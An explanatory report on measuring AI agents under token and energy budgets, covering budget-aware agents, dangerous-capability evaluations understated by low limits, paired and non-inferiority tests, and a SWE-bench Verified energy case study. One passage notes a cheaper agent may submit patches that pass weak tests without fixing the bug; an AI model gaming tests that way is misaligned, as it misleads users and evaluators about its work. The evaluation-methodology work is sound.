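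Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested agents that search the web. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't told its budget, it made about 14 searches per question whether it was allowed 30 or 100. When the scaffold showed the remaining budget after each step, accuracy rose from 10.3% to 12.8% at a limit of ten calls per tool, and from 12.6% to 14.6% at a limit of 100. Some of the gain may have come from the scaffold's advice on how to use the tools at different budgets.

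Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, controlled for this with a placebo. They gave a small open model 136 short programs to repair. In one condition the prompt stated the token limit, and in another it contained an unrelated sentence of the same length. The model ran four times on each program in each condition. For most programs, the limit was about 1,500 tokens per run, enough for roughly two repair attempts.

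| Condition | Pass rate | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| No limit of this kind | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| Limit, nothing added to the prompt | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| Limit, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 992 |
| Limit, stated in the prompt | 57.9% | 1,053 |

Knowing the budget seems to have added nothing. Compared with an unchanged prompt, stating the limit improved results by 4.4 points and adding an unrelated sentence improved them by 7.2, a difference of −2.8 points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to 0.7). A run with a limit the agent doesn't know about is equivalent to a longer run cut short at that limit, so for this model and these tasks, a curve from uncut runs would have been accurate enough.

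That result may not carry over to long tasks, since an agent with room for two attempts has little to plan. Stronger models could make more use of the information, but they may also use it badly. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that five leading agents underestimated how much more they would need and kept using their budget on tasks they were unlikely to finish.

One advantage of cutting long runs short, rather than running each limit separately, is that chance can't create a false difference between limits. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Nemotron-3-Ultra solved 21 of 30 problems in its first run at the standard limits and 27 in each of two reruns. Comparing that first run with a single run at other limits could have made chance look like an effect of the budget. One set of long runs is cheaper and more precise if the agent doesn't know its limit. If users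 will tell the agent its limit, the evaluator needs several separate runs at each limit.

### Dangerous capabilities and low budgets

For a safety evaluation, a low limit can make a dangerous model look harmless. AISI gives the example of a model that passes 5% of hacking tasks with 2 million tokens and might pass 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment. In the tests with Irregular, about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker could easily afford that, so results under a limit chosen to suit the evaluator's budget are weak evidence of what an attacker could do.

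Fixed limits affect long tasks first. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for each of 289 hacking and software tasks with the time a skilled person would take. Tokens rose with human time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. Long tasks had fewer successful runs from which to take the minimum. This probably exaggerates the trend somewhat, but it can hardly explain a pattern that spans several orders of magnitude. With less than 30 million tokens, no model AISI tested completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

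Time horizons depend heavily on the token limit. For the best models on AISI's hacking tasks, the horizon for 80% success rose from about two hours to 14 hours when the limit went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The trend over the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so a low budget can make progress look slower than it is.

The evidence for large gains from bigger budgets is strongest in hacking, where agents can test whether an attack works. Two findings could explain why doubling a model's limit on Cybench had no effect in one exercise. AISI and Irregular found that older models gained much less from large budgets. AISI's success rates also rose by about the same amount with each doubling of the budget. In its example, one doubling would add only about five percentage points, which might not be detectable in a small test.

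### Reasons to keep a fixed budget

AISI still uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens to track progress. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what models can do, but a constant limit makes new results comparable with old ones. The limit also keeps costs down. At $10 a run, five runs at each of the 71 hacking challenges would cost about $3,550 per model, and benchmarks with hundreds of tasks would cost several times as much.

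The token limit also helps distinguish models by keeping their scores below the maximum, but by May 2026 it was too high to do so. Claude Mythos Preview passed all six tasks of more than eight hours on every attempt within the limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 passed five of them on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. A tighter limit would separate the two models again, but mostly by how efficiently they use tokens, while longer tasks would show more about what they can do.

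If an agent doesn't know its token limit, evaluators can report both a fixed-budget result and a curve from the same runs. A run allowed 50 million tokens also records the result at 2.5 million, which can be compared with other results at that budget. Raising the limit uses more tokens only on runs that would have hit the lower one.

An overall curve, like an overall pass rate, can hide losses on hard tasks. Plotting a separate curve for each difficulty bin would show the budget below which an agent stops solving the hard ones, and it requires no further runs.

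## Testing that cost fell and success did not

Studies of more efficient agents usually claim that the agents use fewer resources and succeed as often. Cho and colleagues report that their design cuts GPU energy by 11 to 30% "while preserving task performance". These two claims need different tests. The evaluator has to show that the saving is too large to be due to chance, and then rule out any loss of performance large enough to matter.

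Finding no statistically significant difference in pass rate does not show that two agents are equally good, though it is often taken to. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, and a cheaper agent fails five that the old agent passed and gains none. Its pass rate is ten points lower, but the usual test gives a p-value of 0.06, just above the customary limit of 0.05. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least this lopsided if the agents were equally good.) If such a result is accepted as showing that success was preserved, a smaller benchmark makes the claim easier to make, because a loss is harder to detect with fewer tasks.

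*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision-making models, sets a better standard. A method counts as more efficient only if its results are worse by less than a margin fixed in advance and the 95% confidence interval for the change in its use of some resource lies entirely below zero.

### Testing the saving

When both agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one agent's cost from the other's on each task, including failed runs. This removes the variation caused by some tasks being expensive for both agents. The differences still have a long tail, because an agent that gets stuck can spend many times the usual amount.

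Suppose a new agent costs one cent less than the old one on the first of 20 tasks, two cents less on the second, and so on up to 19 cents less on the nineteenth. On the last task it gets stuck and costs $5 more. It is cheaper on 19 of the 20 tasks, but the total bill rises by $3.10.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, then compares the sum of the ranks for savings with the sum for increases. Here the savings have ranks 1 to 19, which add up to 190, and the one increase has rank 20. If neither agent were systematically cheaper, each sum would be about 105. The p-value is 0.0007, which is strong evidence of a saving. It would be the same if the last task had cost $500 more, because that task would still have rank 20. The test describes a typical task, and its result can be badly misleading about the mean when the differences are lopsided.

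The evaluator can test the mean directly with a bootstrap, drawing 20 tasks at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and calculating the mean difference. After perhaps 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. About 36% of the samples leave out the expensive task and show a saving, while the rest show an increase. The interval includes zero, so the data don't show whether the agent is cheaper on average. That is the right conclusion for whoever pays the bill, although an interval that depends on one task is unreliable. For a percentage saving, the evaluator resamples tasks the same way and recalculates the ratio of total costs each time.

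Resampling tasks doesn't capture changes in energy use from one session to the next. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) compared compressed versions of a coding model on a laptop, using 542 short programming problems. A version with 7 billion parameters used 2.03 times as much energy per solved problem as one with 3 billion, with a bootstrap interval of 1.91 to 2.17. Patodiya then reran both on 164 of the problems in five alternating pairs of sessions. The models wrote exactly the same answers every time, but their energy use varied between sessions, and the ratio was 1.93 with a wider interval of 1.72 to 2.16. Evaluators who measure energy or time should therefore alternate the agents, so that a busy or overheated machine doesn't affect only one of them.

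### Tasks that only one agent passes

Pass rates also need a paired test. Suppose two agents each run once on 500 tasks. The old agent alone passes 20 tasks, the new agent alone passes 18, and on the other 462 both pass or both fail. McNemar's test uses only the 38 tasks with different outcomes. Its p-value here is 0.87, which means that 38 flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 18 about 87% of the time.

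Across the 40 pairs of models in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the paired test typically needed less than half as many tasks as the standard formula for independent samples calls for (a median factor of 2.15).

Even so, small benchmarks can miss real differences. If all the disagreements favour one agent, five disagreements give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.06 and six give 0.03. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) concludes that the exact test can't detect an observed gap smaller than 6/*n* on a benchmark of *n* tasks, which is 12.5 points on 48 tasks. Agents usually disagree in both directions, so the true gap would have to be 20.7 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power). *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that 60 tasks give only a 7.9% chance of detecting the improvement from a method that fixes 5% of tasks and breaks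 none. An 80% chance would take 157 tasks.

### Ruling out a loss

A non-inferiority test checks whether the data rule out a loss as large as some margin *m*. As *Suitability Filter* (2025) explains, the test reverses the usual starting assumption by presuming that the new method is worse by more than *m* until the data show otherwise. A small benchmark therefore makes it harder to support the claim that success did not fall by more than *m*.

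Let *b* be the number of tasks that only the old agent passes, *c* the number that only the new agent passes, and *n* the number of tasks. The estimated change in pass rate and its standard error (a measure of how far chance typically moves the estimate) are

*d* = (*c* − *b*)/*n*

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The new agent is non-inferior if the one-sided 95% lower bound is above −*m*:

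*d* − 1.645 × SE > −*m*

In the example, *d* is (18 − 20)/500 = −0.4 points and the standard error is √37.99/500 = 1.23 points. The lower bound is −0.4 − 1.645 × 1.23 = −2.4 points, so the new agent passes a test with a margin of 3.5 points and fails one with a margin of 2 points.

Failing the stricter test doesn't show that the new agent is two points worse. With this rate of disagreement, even two equally good agents would pass the two-point test only about half the time. If *D* is the share of tasks on which the outcomes differ, and the agents really are equally good, then 80% power needs about

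*n* = 6.2 × *D*/*m*²

tasks. For *D* = 7.6% and a margin of two points, that is nearly 1,200 tasks.

Real comparisons are often harder than this one. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined the published results of the 30 best agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that agents next to each other in the ranking had different outcomes on a median of 61 tasks. If 61 disagreements were split evenly between two agents, the lower bound would be −2.6 points.

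Patodiya's study illustrates both kinds of test. The smaller model solved 48 problems that the larger one missed, and the larger solved 45 that the smaller missed. McNemar's test found no difference (p = 0.84), but that alone does not show that the smaller model was as good. The 90% interval for the smaller model's advantage ran from −2.4 to 3.5 points, and its lower end is the same as a one-sided 95% bound. The smaller model therefore passed a three-point non-inferiority test while using half the energy. This result is weaker because Patodiya chose the margin after seeing the data, as the study acknowledges, and the smaller model would have failed with a two-point margin.

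### Where the margin comes from

The word "non-inferior" means little without the margin. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia, which allowed a margin of eight points. The trial found a difference of 0.1 points, with a 90% interval of −3.8 to 3.9. This result was well within the trial's margin but would have failed every margin in the examples above.

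For agents, the saving suggests an upper limit on the margin. If the new agent saves *s* per run and a solved task is worth *V*, a drop of *s*/*V* in pass rate cancels the saving. An agent that saves ten cents per run on tasks worth $10 breaks even if its pass rate falls by one percentage point, so a margin of two or three points would allow changes that leave the user worse off. If failures also do damage, the margin should be smaller still.

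Researchers often set the margin by the smallest difference their benchmark can detect. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* says that its two-point margin is based on the precision of the measurement, and it recommends a smaller one where mistakes have serious consequences. *CoVeR* (2026), a study of search agents that skip some verification steps, also set a two-point margin in advance, close to the smallest effect it could detect. Setting the margin in advance prevents researchers from fitting it to the result, but it doesn't show that a two-point loss is acceptable.

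The mix of tasks also affects how hard a margin is to meet. Suppose the evaluator adds 500 trivial tasks that both agents pass. The estimated change shrinks to −0.2 points and the lower bound to −1.2, so the new agent now passes the two-point test it failed before, although neither agent has changed. McNemar's test still gives 0.87. *CoVeR* notes that including one of its three datasets, on which the difference between the methods hardly varied, tightened the overall interval.

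### What an overall margin allows on hard tasks

Because the overall change is a weighted sum of the changes in the bins, an overall margin gives little protection to a small bin. If a bin holds 22 of 500 tasks, or 4.4%, and nothing changes elsewhere, a two-point overall loss corresponds to a loss of

2/0.044 = 45 points

in that bin. An agent that passed fewer than 45% of the hard tasks could lose all of them and stay within the margin.

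The test is somewhat stricter than the margin alone because it also allows for chance. If the new agent loses five of the 22 hard tasks and matches the old one on all other tasks, the lower bound is −1.7 points, so it still passes with a two-point margin. With a 3.5-point margin, it could lose 11 of the 22 and still pass.

The remedy is to set a separate margin for hard tasks, but testing it takes a large sample. Agents tend to disagree more often on tasks near the limit of their ability. If two agents disagree on 20% of hard tasks, ruling out a ten-point loss with 80% power takes about 124 hard tasks, and ruling out a five-point loss takes about 500. With only 22 hard tasks, the smallest margin that can be tested with 80% power is about 24 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) notes more generally that the smallest detectable effect is specific to each comparison,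 because it depends on how often the two systems disagree as well as on the number of tasks.

An evaluator with 22 hard tasks therefore can't show that performance on them was preserved, unless the non-inferiority margin is very wide. The report should give the overall non-inferiority result and the hard-bin result with its interval, and state that it is undecided whether performance on the hard tasks was preserved.

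### Intervals for small bins

The usual interval for a pass rate *p* is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many observations follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks with known pass rates to see how often such intervals contain the true value. Even with 100 tasks, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also did badly on small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software provides, or a simple Bayesian one.

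The difference is plain for a bin of 22 tasks.

| Passes | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 22 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 15% |
| 11 of 22 | 29% to 71% | 31% to 69% |
| 20 of 22 | 79% to 103% | 72% to 97% |

When an agent fails all 22 tasks, the usual interval for its pass rate runs from 0% to 0%, as if the agent were certain to fail every similar task. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 15%.

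Each of these intervals describes a single agent. Two agents' intervals can overlap even when a paired test finds a clear difference, so comparing agents within a bin still requires the paired outcomes. Under the six-disagreement rule, an observed loss of less than 27 points on 22 tasks cannot be significant.

### Comparing the effect between bins

Testing each bin separately also raises the chance of a false positive. With four independent bins, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 19%. Holm's method brings it back to 5% by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. A claim that the agent is non-inferior in every bin needs no correction, because every test has to succeed. But if each test has 80% power, all four succeed only 41% of the time, even when the agents are equally good.

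Separate tests also don't show whether the new agent lost more on hard tasks than on others. A loss may be significant in the hard bin (p = 0.03) but not in the medium bin (p = 0.06) and still be almost the same size in both. The evaluator should instead test the interaction, which is the change on hard tasks minus the change on the others.

Suppose that in the 500-task example, the 22 hard tasks include five that only the old agent passes and one that only the new agent passes.

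| | Old agent only | New agent only | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 hard tasks | 5 | 1 | −18.2 points | 10.4 |
| 478 other tasks | 15 | 17 | +0.4 points | 1.2 |
| All 500 | 20 | 18 | −0.4 points | 1.2 |

The interaction is −18.2 − 0.4 = −18.6 points. Its standard error is √(10.4² + 1.2²) = 10.5, which gives a p-value of 0.08, though this is rough with so few hard tasks. Fisher's exact test, which tests whether the direction of the disagreements differs between the two groups, gives a p-value of 0.18. An almost perfect overall result is therefore compatible with a serious loss on hard tasks, but there are too few data to confirm that loss or rule it out. If each task has a numerical difficulty rating, a regression that lets the gap between the agents change steadily with difficulty will usually have more power than separate bins.

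Liu and colleagues used the same kind of test to check whether how much one scaffold outperforms another depends on the model. They resampled the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and made nine comparisons, six of which remained significant after Holm's correction. In one comparison, the scaffold that did better with Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with GPT-4o, a swing of 15 points. Interactions of that size can be detected with 500 tasks, but when results are compared across difficulty bins, the smallest bin limits the precision.

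### Sharing information between bins

A hierarchical model pulls each bin's estimate toward the average, which makes the estimates for small bins less erratic. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses one to steady the results for a group of 200 questions alongside groups of 10,000 and 20,000. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses similar models to end an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough.

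In a simple version, the model keeps a share *w* of the gap between a bin's own result and the average:

*w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + SE²)

Here *τ* is how much the true changes typically differ between bins. Each bin's estimate moves a small part of the way to the average if its result is precise, and most of the way if it is noisy.

The estimate depends heavily on *τ*. In the example, the hard bin's change is −18.2 points with a standard error of 10.4. The model shrinks the estimated loss to 3.7 points if *τ* is five points, but only to 12.4 if *τ* is 15. Three or four bins contain very little information about *τ*, so the analyst largely has to choose it. Choosing a small value amounts to assuming that hard tasks behave like the rest, which is the point in dispute. Hierarchical models are more convincing when *τ* can be estimated from dozens of groups or from earlier comparisons of similar agents.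 Otherwise, the evaluator should show the unpooled result and try several values of *τ*.

### More runs or more tasks

An estimated difference between two agents varies for two reasons. Each run is partly a matter of luck, and the benchmark is only a sample of possible tasks. With *n* tasks and *k* runs per agent on each, the variance of the difference is

(*T* + *R*/*k*)/*n*

where *T* is the variance of the true gap from task to task and *R* is the variance due to luck in a single pair of runs. Adding tasks reduces both parts, whereas repeating runs reduces only the second.

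In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified to measure how much pass rates vary by chance. Each configuration's highest and lowest pass rates were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Setting the temperature to zero, which is meant to make a model's choices deterministic, did not remove the variation. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. At that level, an evaluator needs about nine full benchmark runs per agent to detect a two-point improvement, or 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

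A standard deviation of 1.5 points implies that two runs of the same agent have different outcomes on about 22% of the tasks, three times the rate in the worked example. If two identical agents each ran once per task, the difference between their pass rates would have a standard error of 2.1 points, and they would fail a three-point non-inferiority test more often than not. Four runs per task would halve the standard error. With repeated runs, the evaluator averages each agent's results within a task and calculates the standard error from the differences between those averages. Bjarnason and colleagues used open models with pass rates between about 16% and 64%. Results for stronger models may vary less between runs on this benchmark because those models pass most of its tasks every time.

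The number of projects the tasks come from also matters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found that 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks drawn from two repositories are about as informative as 26 drawn at random, because an agent tends to do similarly well on tasks from the same project. Much of this effect came from differences in difficulty between projects, so it should be weaker within a difficulty bin. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a non-inferiority test for tasks clustered this way, but a hard bin with tasks from only two or three projects has too few clusters to estimate how much projects differ.

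### Statistical tiers and errors in the tests

Leaderboards have the same problem on a larger scale. Dong and colleagues grouped the leading agents on SWE-bench Verified into statistical tiers, moving down the ranking and starting a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the current tier's leader. They limited the chance of any false split to 5%. The top ten agents formed a single tier. The test could detect a gap of about 6.3 points with 80% power, but the ten agents' scores spanned only 3.6 points, and the largest gap between neighbours was 1.4.

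The number of tiers depends on how strictly the method corrects for multiple comparisons. Liu and colleagues divided the top 30 into three tiers without a correction and two with Holm's. They found no significant difference within any of the 29 pairs of neighbours. At the observed rates of disagreement, separating the typical pair of leaders would take about 26,000 similar tasks. Removing the tasks that all the leaders pass or all fail makes the gaps look wider but separates no more pairs, because those tasks don't affect the paired test.

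Liu and colleagues stress that sharing a tier with the leader is not evidence that a cheaper agent is as good. The cheaper agent could be three points worse and still share the tier. A buyer who wants to use the cheapest agent in the top tier should first run a non-inferiority test against the leader.

Errors in the benchmark's tests add uncertainty that no confidence interval includes. Dong and colleagues used the results of a project that had rechecked the top 30 agents' passing patches with stronger tests. These rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passes, and the rate for individual agents ranged from 10.8% to 23.2%. Rejection rates typically differed between agents by about two percentage points more than chance would explain, while neighbours on the leaderboard were usually 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Correcting the verdicts reduced the top tier from 23 agents to five.

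Such errors do the most harm if the cheaper agent writes more patches that pass weak tests without fixing the bug, for example because it stops as soon as the visible tests pass. Its measured pass rate could then stay within a two-point margin while its real success rate falls by more than that. Rechecking the tasks that only one agent passes would catch some of these patches with little work, but would miss wrong patches on tasks that both agents appear to pass.

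### Reduced task sets

Full benchmark runs are expensive, so several 2026 studies looked for smaller sets of tasks that give the same result. These studies mostly focused on which agent is better overall, and following their advice can make a test of hard tasks worse.

Ndzomga recommends keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier runs passed. Across seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and preserved the ranking of agents with an average correlation of about 0.94. Using only the hardest tasks gave a much worse ranking (0.64), because nearly every agent fails them. Ndzomga therefore treats the hardest tasks as noise. This is reasonable for ranking agents, but it discards the tasks where making an agent cheaper is most likely to have lowered its pass rate.

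*HSPR* (2026) estimates an agent's score from 5% to 20% of the tasks by pooling tasks with the same record of passes and failures among earlier agents. Of the 2,294 tasks in the full SWE-bench, 41.3% had not been solved by any earlier agent, and new agents passed only 1.84% of those. Assuming that a new agent fails them all would lower its score by less than one point, but would leave out the first successes on the hardest tasks.

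Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed completed benchmarks to find how many tasks it takes to reach the same verdict on a pair of agents as the full set. A partial run counted as enough if it gave few wrong verdicts, left at most a quarter of comparisons undecided, and kept the mix of repositories, difficulty levels or subject areas (depending on the benchmark) roughly in proportion. AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, needed 15% of its tasks, and the customer-service benchmark tau-bench needed 25%. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and running only 25% of its tasks left 94% of comparisons undecided.

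Random samples almost always broke the rule about groups. At a quarter of the tasks, they failed it 99.96% of the time on AppWorld and on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. This rate overstates the problem, because a sample fails if it is one task short in a single group. Starting with the cheapest tasks caused more serious trouble. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter cost only 11.5% as much as the full set, but it never had the required mix of subject areas. In four of the five cases where one agent was more than five points better on the full benchmark, the cheap tasks did not show the difference. The error rate is uncertain because the check covered only six pairs of agents, but cheap tasks are usually short, and a sample of them will tend to leave out the hard bin.

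An evaluator who has to save money can run every hard task and a random sample of the easy ones, then weight each bin's pass rate by the bin's share of the full benchmark. This keeps all the evidence on hard tasks and gives an unbiased overall pass rate. The cost falls by a smaller fraction than the number of tasks run, because the hard tasks account for much of the cost.

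## A worked case: software agents on SWE-bench Verified, by input length

Cho and colleagues' 2026 study of ways to reduce software agents' energy use reports pass rate and GPU energy for each difficulty bin, so readers can check its averages against its results on hard tasks. Some of its conclusions are well supported, but others depend on a handful of tasks.

### The design

The study ran the multi-agent systems HyperAgent and BOAD once on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It used two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The second model uses 3 billion of its parameters for each token.

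The tasks fall into four groups by the largest input in each task's single-agent reference run: 36 tasks had at most 32,000 tokens, 312 had between 32,000 and 64,000, 130 had between 64,000 and 96,000, and 22 had more than 96,000. Below, "easier" means the 348 tasks in the two lower groups, and "harder" means the 152 in the two upper groups.

The study tested three changes to the agents:

- The Librarian is a sub-agent that only searches the repository. It remembers earlier searches in the same run. It answers with file names and line numbers, and the scaffold then inserts the code, so the model doesn't have to write it out.
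- Dropping old outputs leaves only the five latest tool results in each agent's conversation.
- Terse prompting tells every agent to leave out articles, pleasantries and hedging. It doesn't affect code or the model's private reasoning.

The number of passes in each bin is the bin's published pass rate multiplied by its number of tasks. For all 20 configurations, total passes divided by total tasks matches the published overall pass rate. Energy is the mean GPU energy per run in kilojoules, excluding idle power.

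| | 35B: easier passes | 35B: harder passes | 35B: energy | 27B: easier passes | 27B: harder passes | 27B: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAgent | 259 | 71 | 25.6 | 266 | 83 | 121.8 |
| with Librarian | 264 | 72 | 22.7 | 265 | 95 | 91.5 |
| with old outputs dropped | 239 | 45 | 34.8 | 265 | 59 | 135.8 |
| with terse prompting | 256 | 75 | 20.0 | 258 | 82 | 79.4 |
| terse, with Librarian | 259 | 72 | 18.6 | 257 | 81 | 66.1 |
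| BOAD | 271 | 78 | 17.5 | 273 | 86 | 89.0 |
| with Librarian | 278 | 80 | 14.7 | 271 | 88 | 71.8 |
| with old outputs dropped | 253 | 63 | 26.9 | 273 | 78 | 122.9 |
| with terse prompting | 261 | 81 | 14.8 | 267 | 84 | 66.2 |
| terse, with Librarian | 275 | 77 | 12.4 | 268 | 89 | 51.2 |

### Dropping old outputs

When HyperAgent ran on the 27B model, dropping old outputs lowered its pass rate from 69.8% to 64.8%. Nearly all of that five-point drop came from the harder tasks.

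| Largest reference input | Tasks | Passes before | Passes after | kJ per run before | kJ per run after | kJ per success before | kJ per success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 32,000 | 36 | 30 | 31 | 33 | 37 | 39 | 43 |
| 32,000–64,000 | 312 | 236 | 234 | 79 | 106 | 105 | 142 |
| 64,000–96,000 | 130 | 75 | 55 | 208 | 218 | 361 | 515 |
| Above 96,000 | 22 | 8 | 4 | 360 | 229 | 990 | 1,262 |
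| All | 500 | 349 | 324 | 122 | 136 | 175 | 210 |

The net loss was one task among the 348 easier ones and 24 among the 152 harder ones. Chance is unlikely to explain the loss on the harder tasks. Cho and colleagues don't publish the outcome of each task, but even if the two versions disagreed on half of the harder tasks, a net loss of 24 would have a p-value of about 0.008.

The same pattern appears in the other three comparisons. Across all four, dropping old outputs lowered the pass rate by a net 2.8 points on easier tasks and 12 points on harder ones. With the 35B model, both systems also lost 18 to 20 easier tasks, so a weaker model may need its old outputs even for easier tasks.

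In the top bin, energy per success rose by 27%, because passes halved while mean energy fell by only 36%. Judged by mean energy alone, this bin would look like the best result of the change. Over the whole benchmark, energy rose by 11%, mostly because of the 312 tasks with inputs between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

Energy use in the top bin may have fallen because the agent lost track of what it had read and submitted sooner. Cho and colleagues report no turn or token counts by bin that could confirm this. BOAD's energy use didn't fall in that bin with either model.

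The energy saved over the 22 tasks was 2,870 kJ, or 0.8 kilowatt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 12 cents of electricity, with four fewer tasks solved. Shorter runs also free up the GPU, which usually costs more than its electricity, but few users would give up four solved tasks for these savings.

#### A study with the opposite result

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) tested the same technique on the same benchmark in *The Complexity Trap* and recommended it. They ran one agent, SWE-agent, in five model set-ups and kept only the ten latest tool outputs. In four of the five, the dollar cost per task fell by 51% to 57%. The pass rate fell significantly in only one set-up, from 40.4% to 36.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on. With the strongest model, Qwen3-Coder 480B, the pass rate went from 53.4% to 54.8%.

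The number of outputs kept probably explains part of the disagreement. When Lindenbauer and colleagues switched to another scaffold, OpenHands, keeping ten outputs made performance much worse, and they had to keep 58 to match the results of summarising the conversation. They suspect that OpenHands needs more because it leaves failed attempts in the conversation, where they take up places among the outputs kept. Cho and colleagues kept five outputs in every setting, so their result is good evidence against keeping five in these two systems but weak evidence against dropping old outputs in general.

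The two studies also measured different resources. Tool outputs make up about 84% of the tokens in an average SWE-agent turn, so removing them can save a lot of money even when it saves little energy. Lindenbauer and colleagues compare pass rates across all tasks together, which could hide a lower pass rate on the longest ones.

### The Librarian and the 22 longest tasks

Adding the Librarian to HyperAgent on the 35B model raised the number of passes from 330 to 336 and cut energy by 11%. Passes rose by one, four and five in the three lower bins but fell from nine to five in the top bin. In the top bin, energy per run fell from 77 to 60 kJ, but energy per success rose from 188 to 262 kJ.

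This looks like the hidden loss that bins are meant to expose, but 22 tasks are too few to establish it. The 95% Wilson interval is 23% to 61% for nine passes and 10% to 43% for five. The paired test can't establish a loss either. If the two versions disagreed on only the four tasks that make up the net loss, the exact p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, and any further disagreement would make it higher.

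However, the data don't rule out a serious loss. If the original HyperAgent passed five tasks that the version with the Librarian failed, and the version with the Librarian passed one that the original failed, the one-sided 95% lower bound is a loss of about 35 points. Cho and colleagues point out the drop and treat all results by bin as descriptive because the bins are small.

The study's other comparisons make chance the more likely explanation. Cho and colleagues compared systems with and without the Librarian eight times, four with ordinary prompts and four with terse ones. Over all eight, adding the Librarian took passes in the top bin from 65 to 67 out of 176. Passes fell from 32 to 27 with the 35B model and rose from 33 to 40 with the 27B model. If two equally good systems disagree on six of 22 tasks, their pass counts will differ by four or more in 22% of comparisons. In eight independent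 comparisons, the chance of at least one such gap is 86%.

Dropping old outputs also led to a loss of four tasks out of 22 in the top bin, which on its own is no stronger evidence than the Librarian's loss there. The evidence against dropping outputs is more convincing because the next bin down also lost 20 tasks, whereas it gained five with the Librarian. Over all eight comparisons, passes on the harder tasks rose from 640 to 654 out of 1,216, so there is no sign of a general loss on those tasks.

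Repeating the runs would help separate a real loss from chance on these tasks. Twenty more runs of both versions on the 22 tasks would use about 17 kilowatt-hours on the GPU, or roughly $2.50 of electricity.

### Where the savings come from

For HyperAgent on the 27B model, harder tasks make up 30% of the tasks and 24% of the passes but use 57% of the energy. They also account for two-thirds of the energy the Librarian saves.

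Cho and colleagues write that the reduction in energy is "largest on the harder tasks". Whether that is true depends on the unit, so the table gives the Librarian's saving per run in kilojoules, with the percentage in brackets.

| | Up to 32,000 | 32,000–64,000 | 64,000–96,000 | Above 96,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAgent, 35B | 4.5 (44%) | 1.4 (8%) | 3.6 (9%) | 17.2 (22%) |
| BOAD, 35B | 2.1 (29%) | 1.5 (12%) | 6.0 (22%) | 3.6 (7%) |
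| HyperAgent, 27B | 7.3 (22%) | 15.0 (19%) | 65.3 (31%) | 80.6 (22%) |
| BOAD, 27B | 5.9 (15%) | 13.5 (19%) | 23.6 (18%) | 50.2 (24%) |

In all four rows, the largest saving in kilojoules is in one of the two upper bins. The largest percentage saving is in one of those bins only with the 27B model; with the 35B model, it is on the easiest tasks. Harder tasks use more energy to begin with, so a larger saving in kilojoules is partly automatic. The percentages give little support to the idea that the Librarian is especially good at long tasks.

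On the 27B model, HyperAgent used 30.4 kJ less per run with the Librarian, and about two thirds of that saving (19.7 kJ) came from the search sub-agent that the Librarian replaced. Nearly all the rest came from the sub-agents that edit files and run tests. By Cho and colleagues' figures, the editor used 24% less energy and the test runner 17% less, although they say that the roles other than search stayed within 10% of their original use. Better search results may have saved those sub-agents some work, or the runs may have differed by chance.

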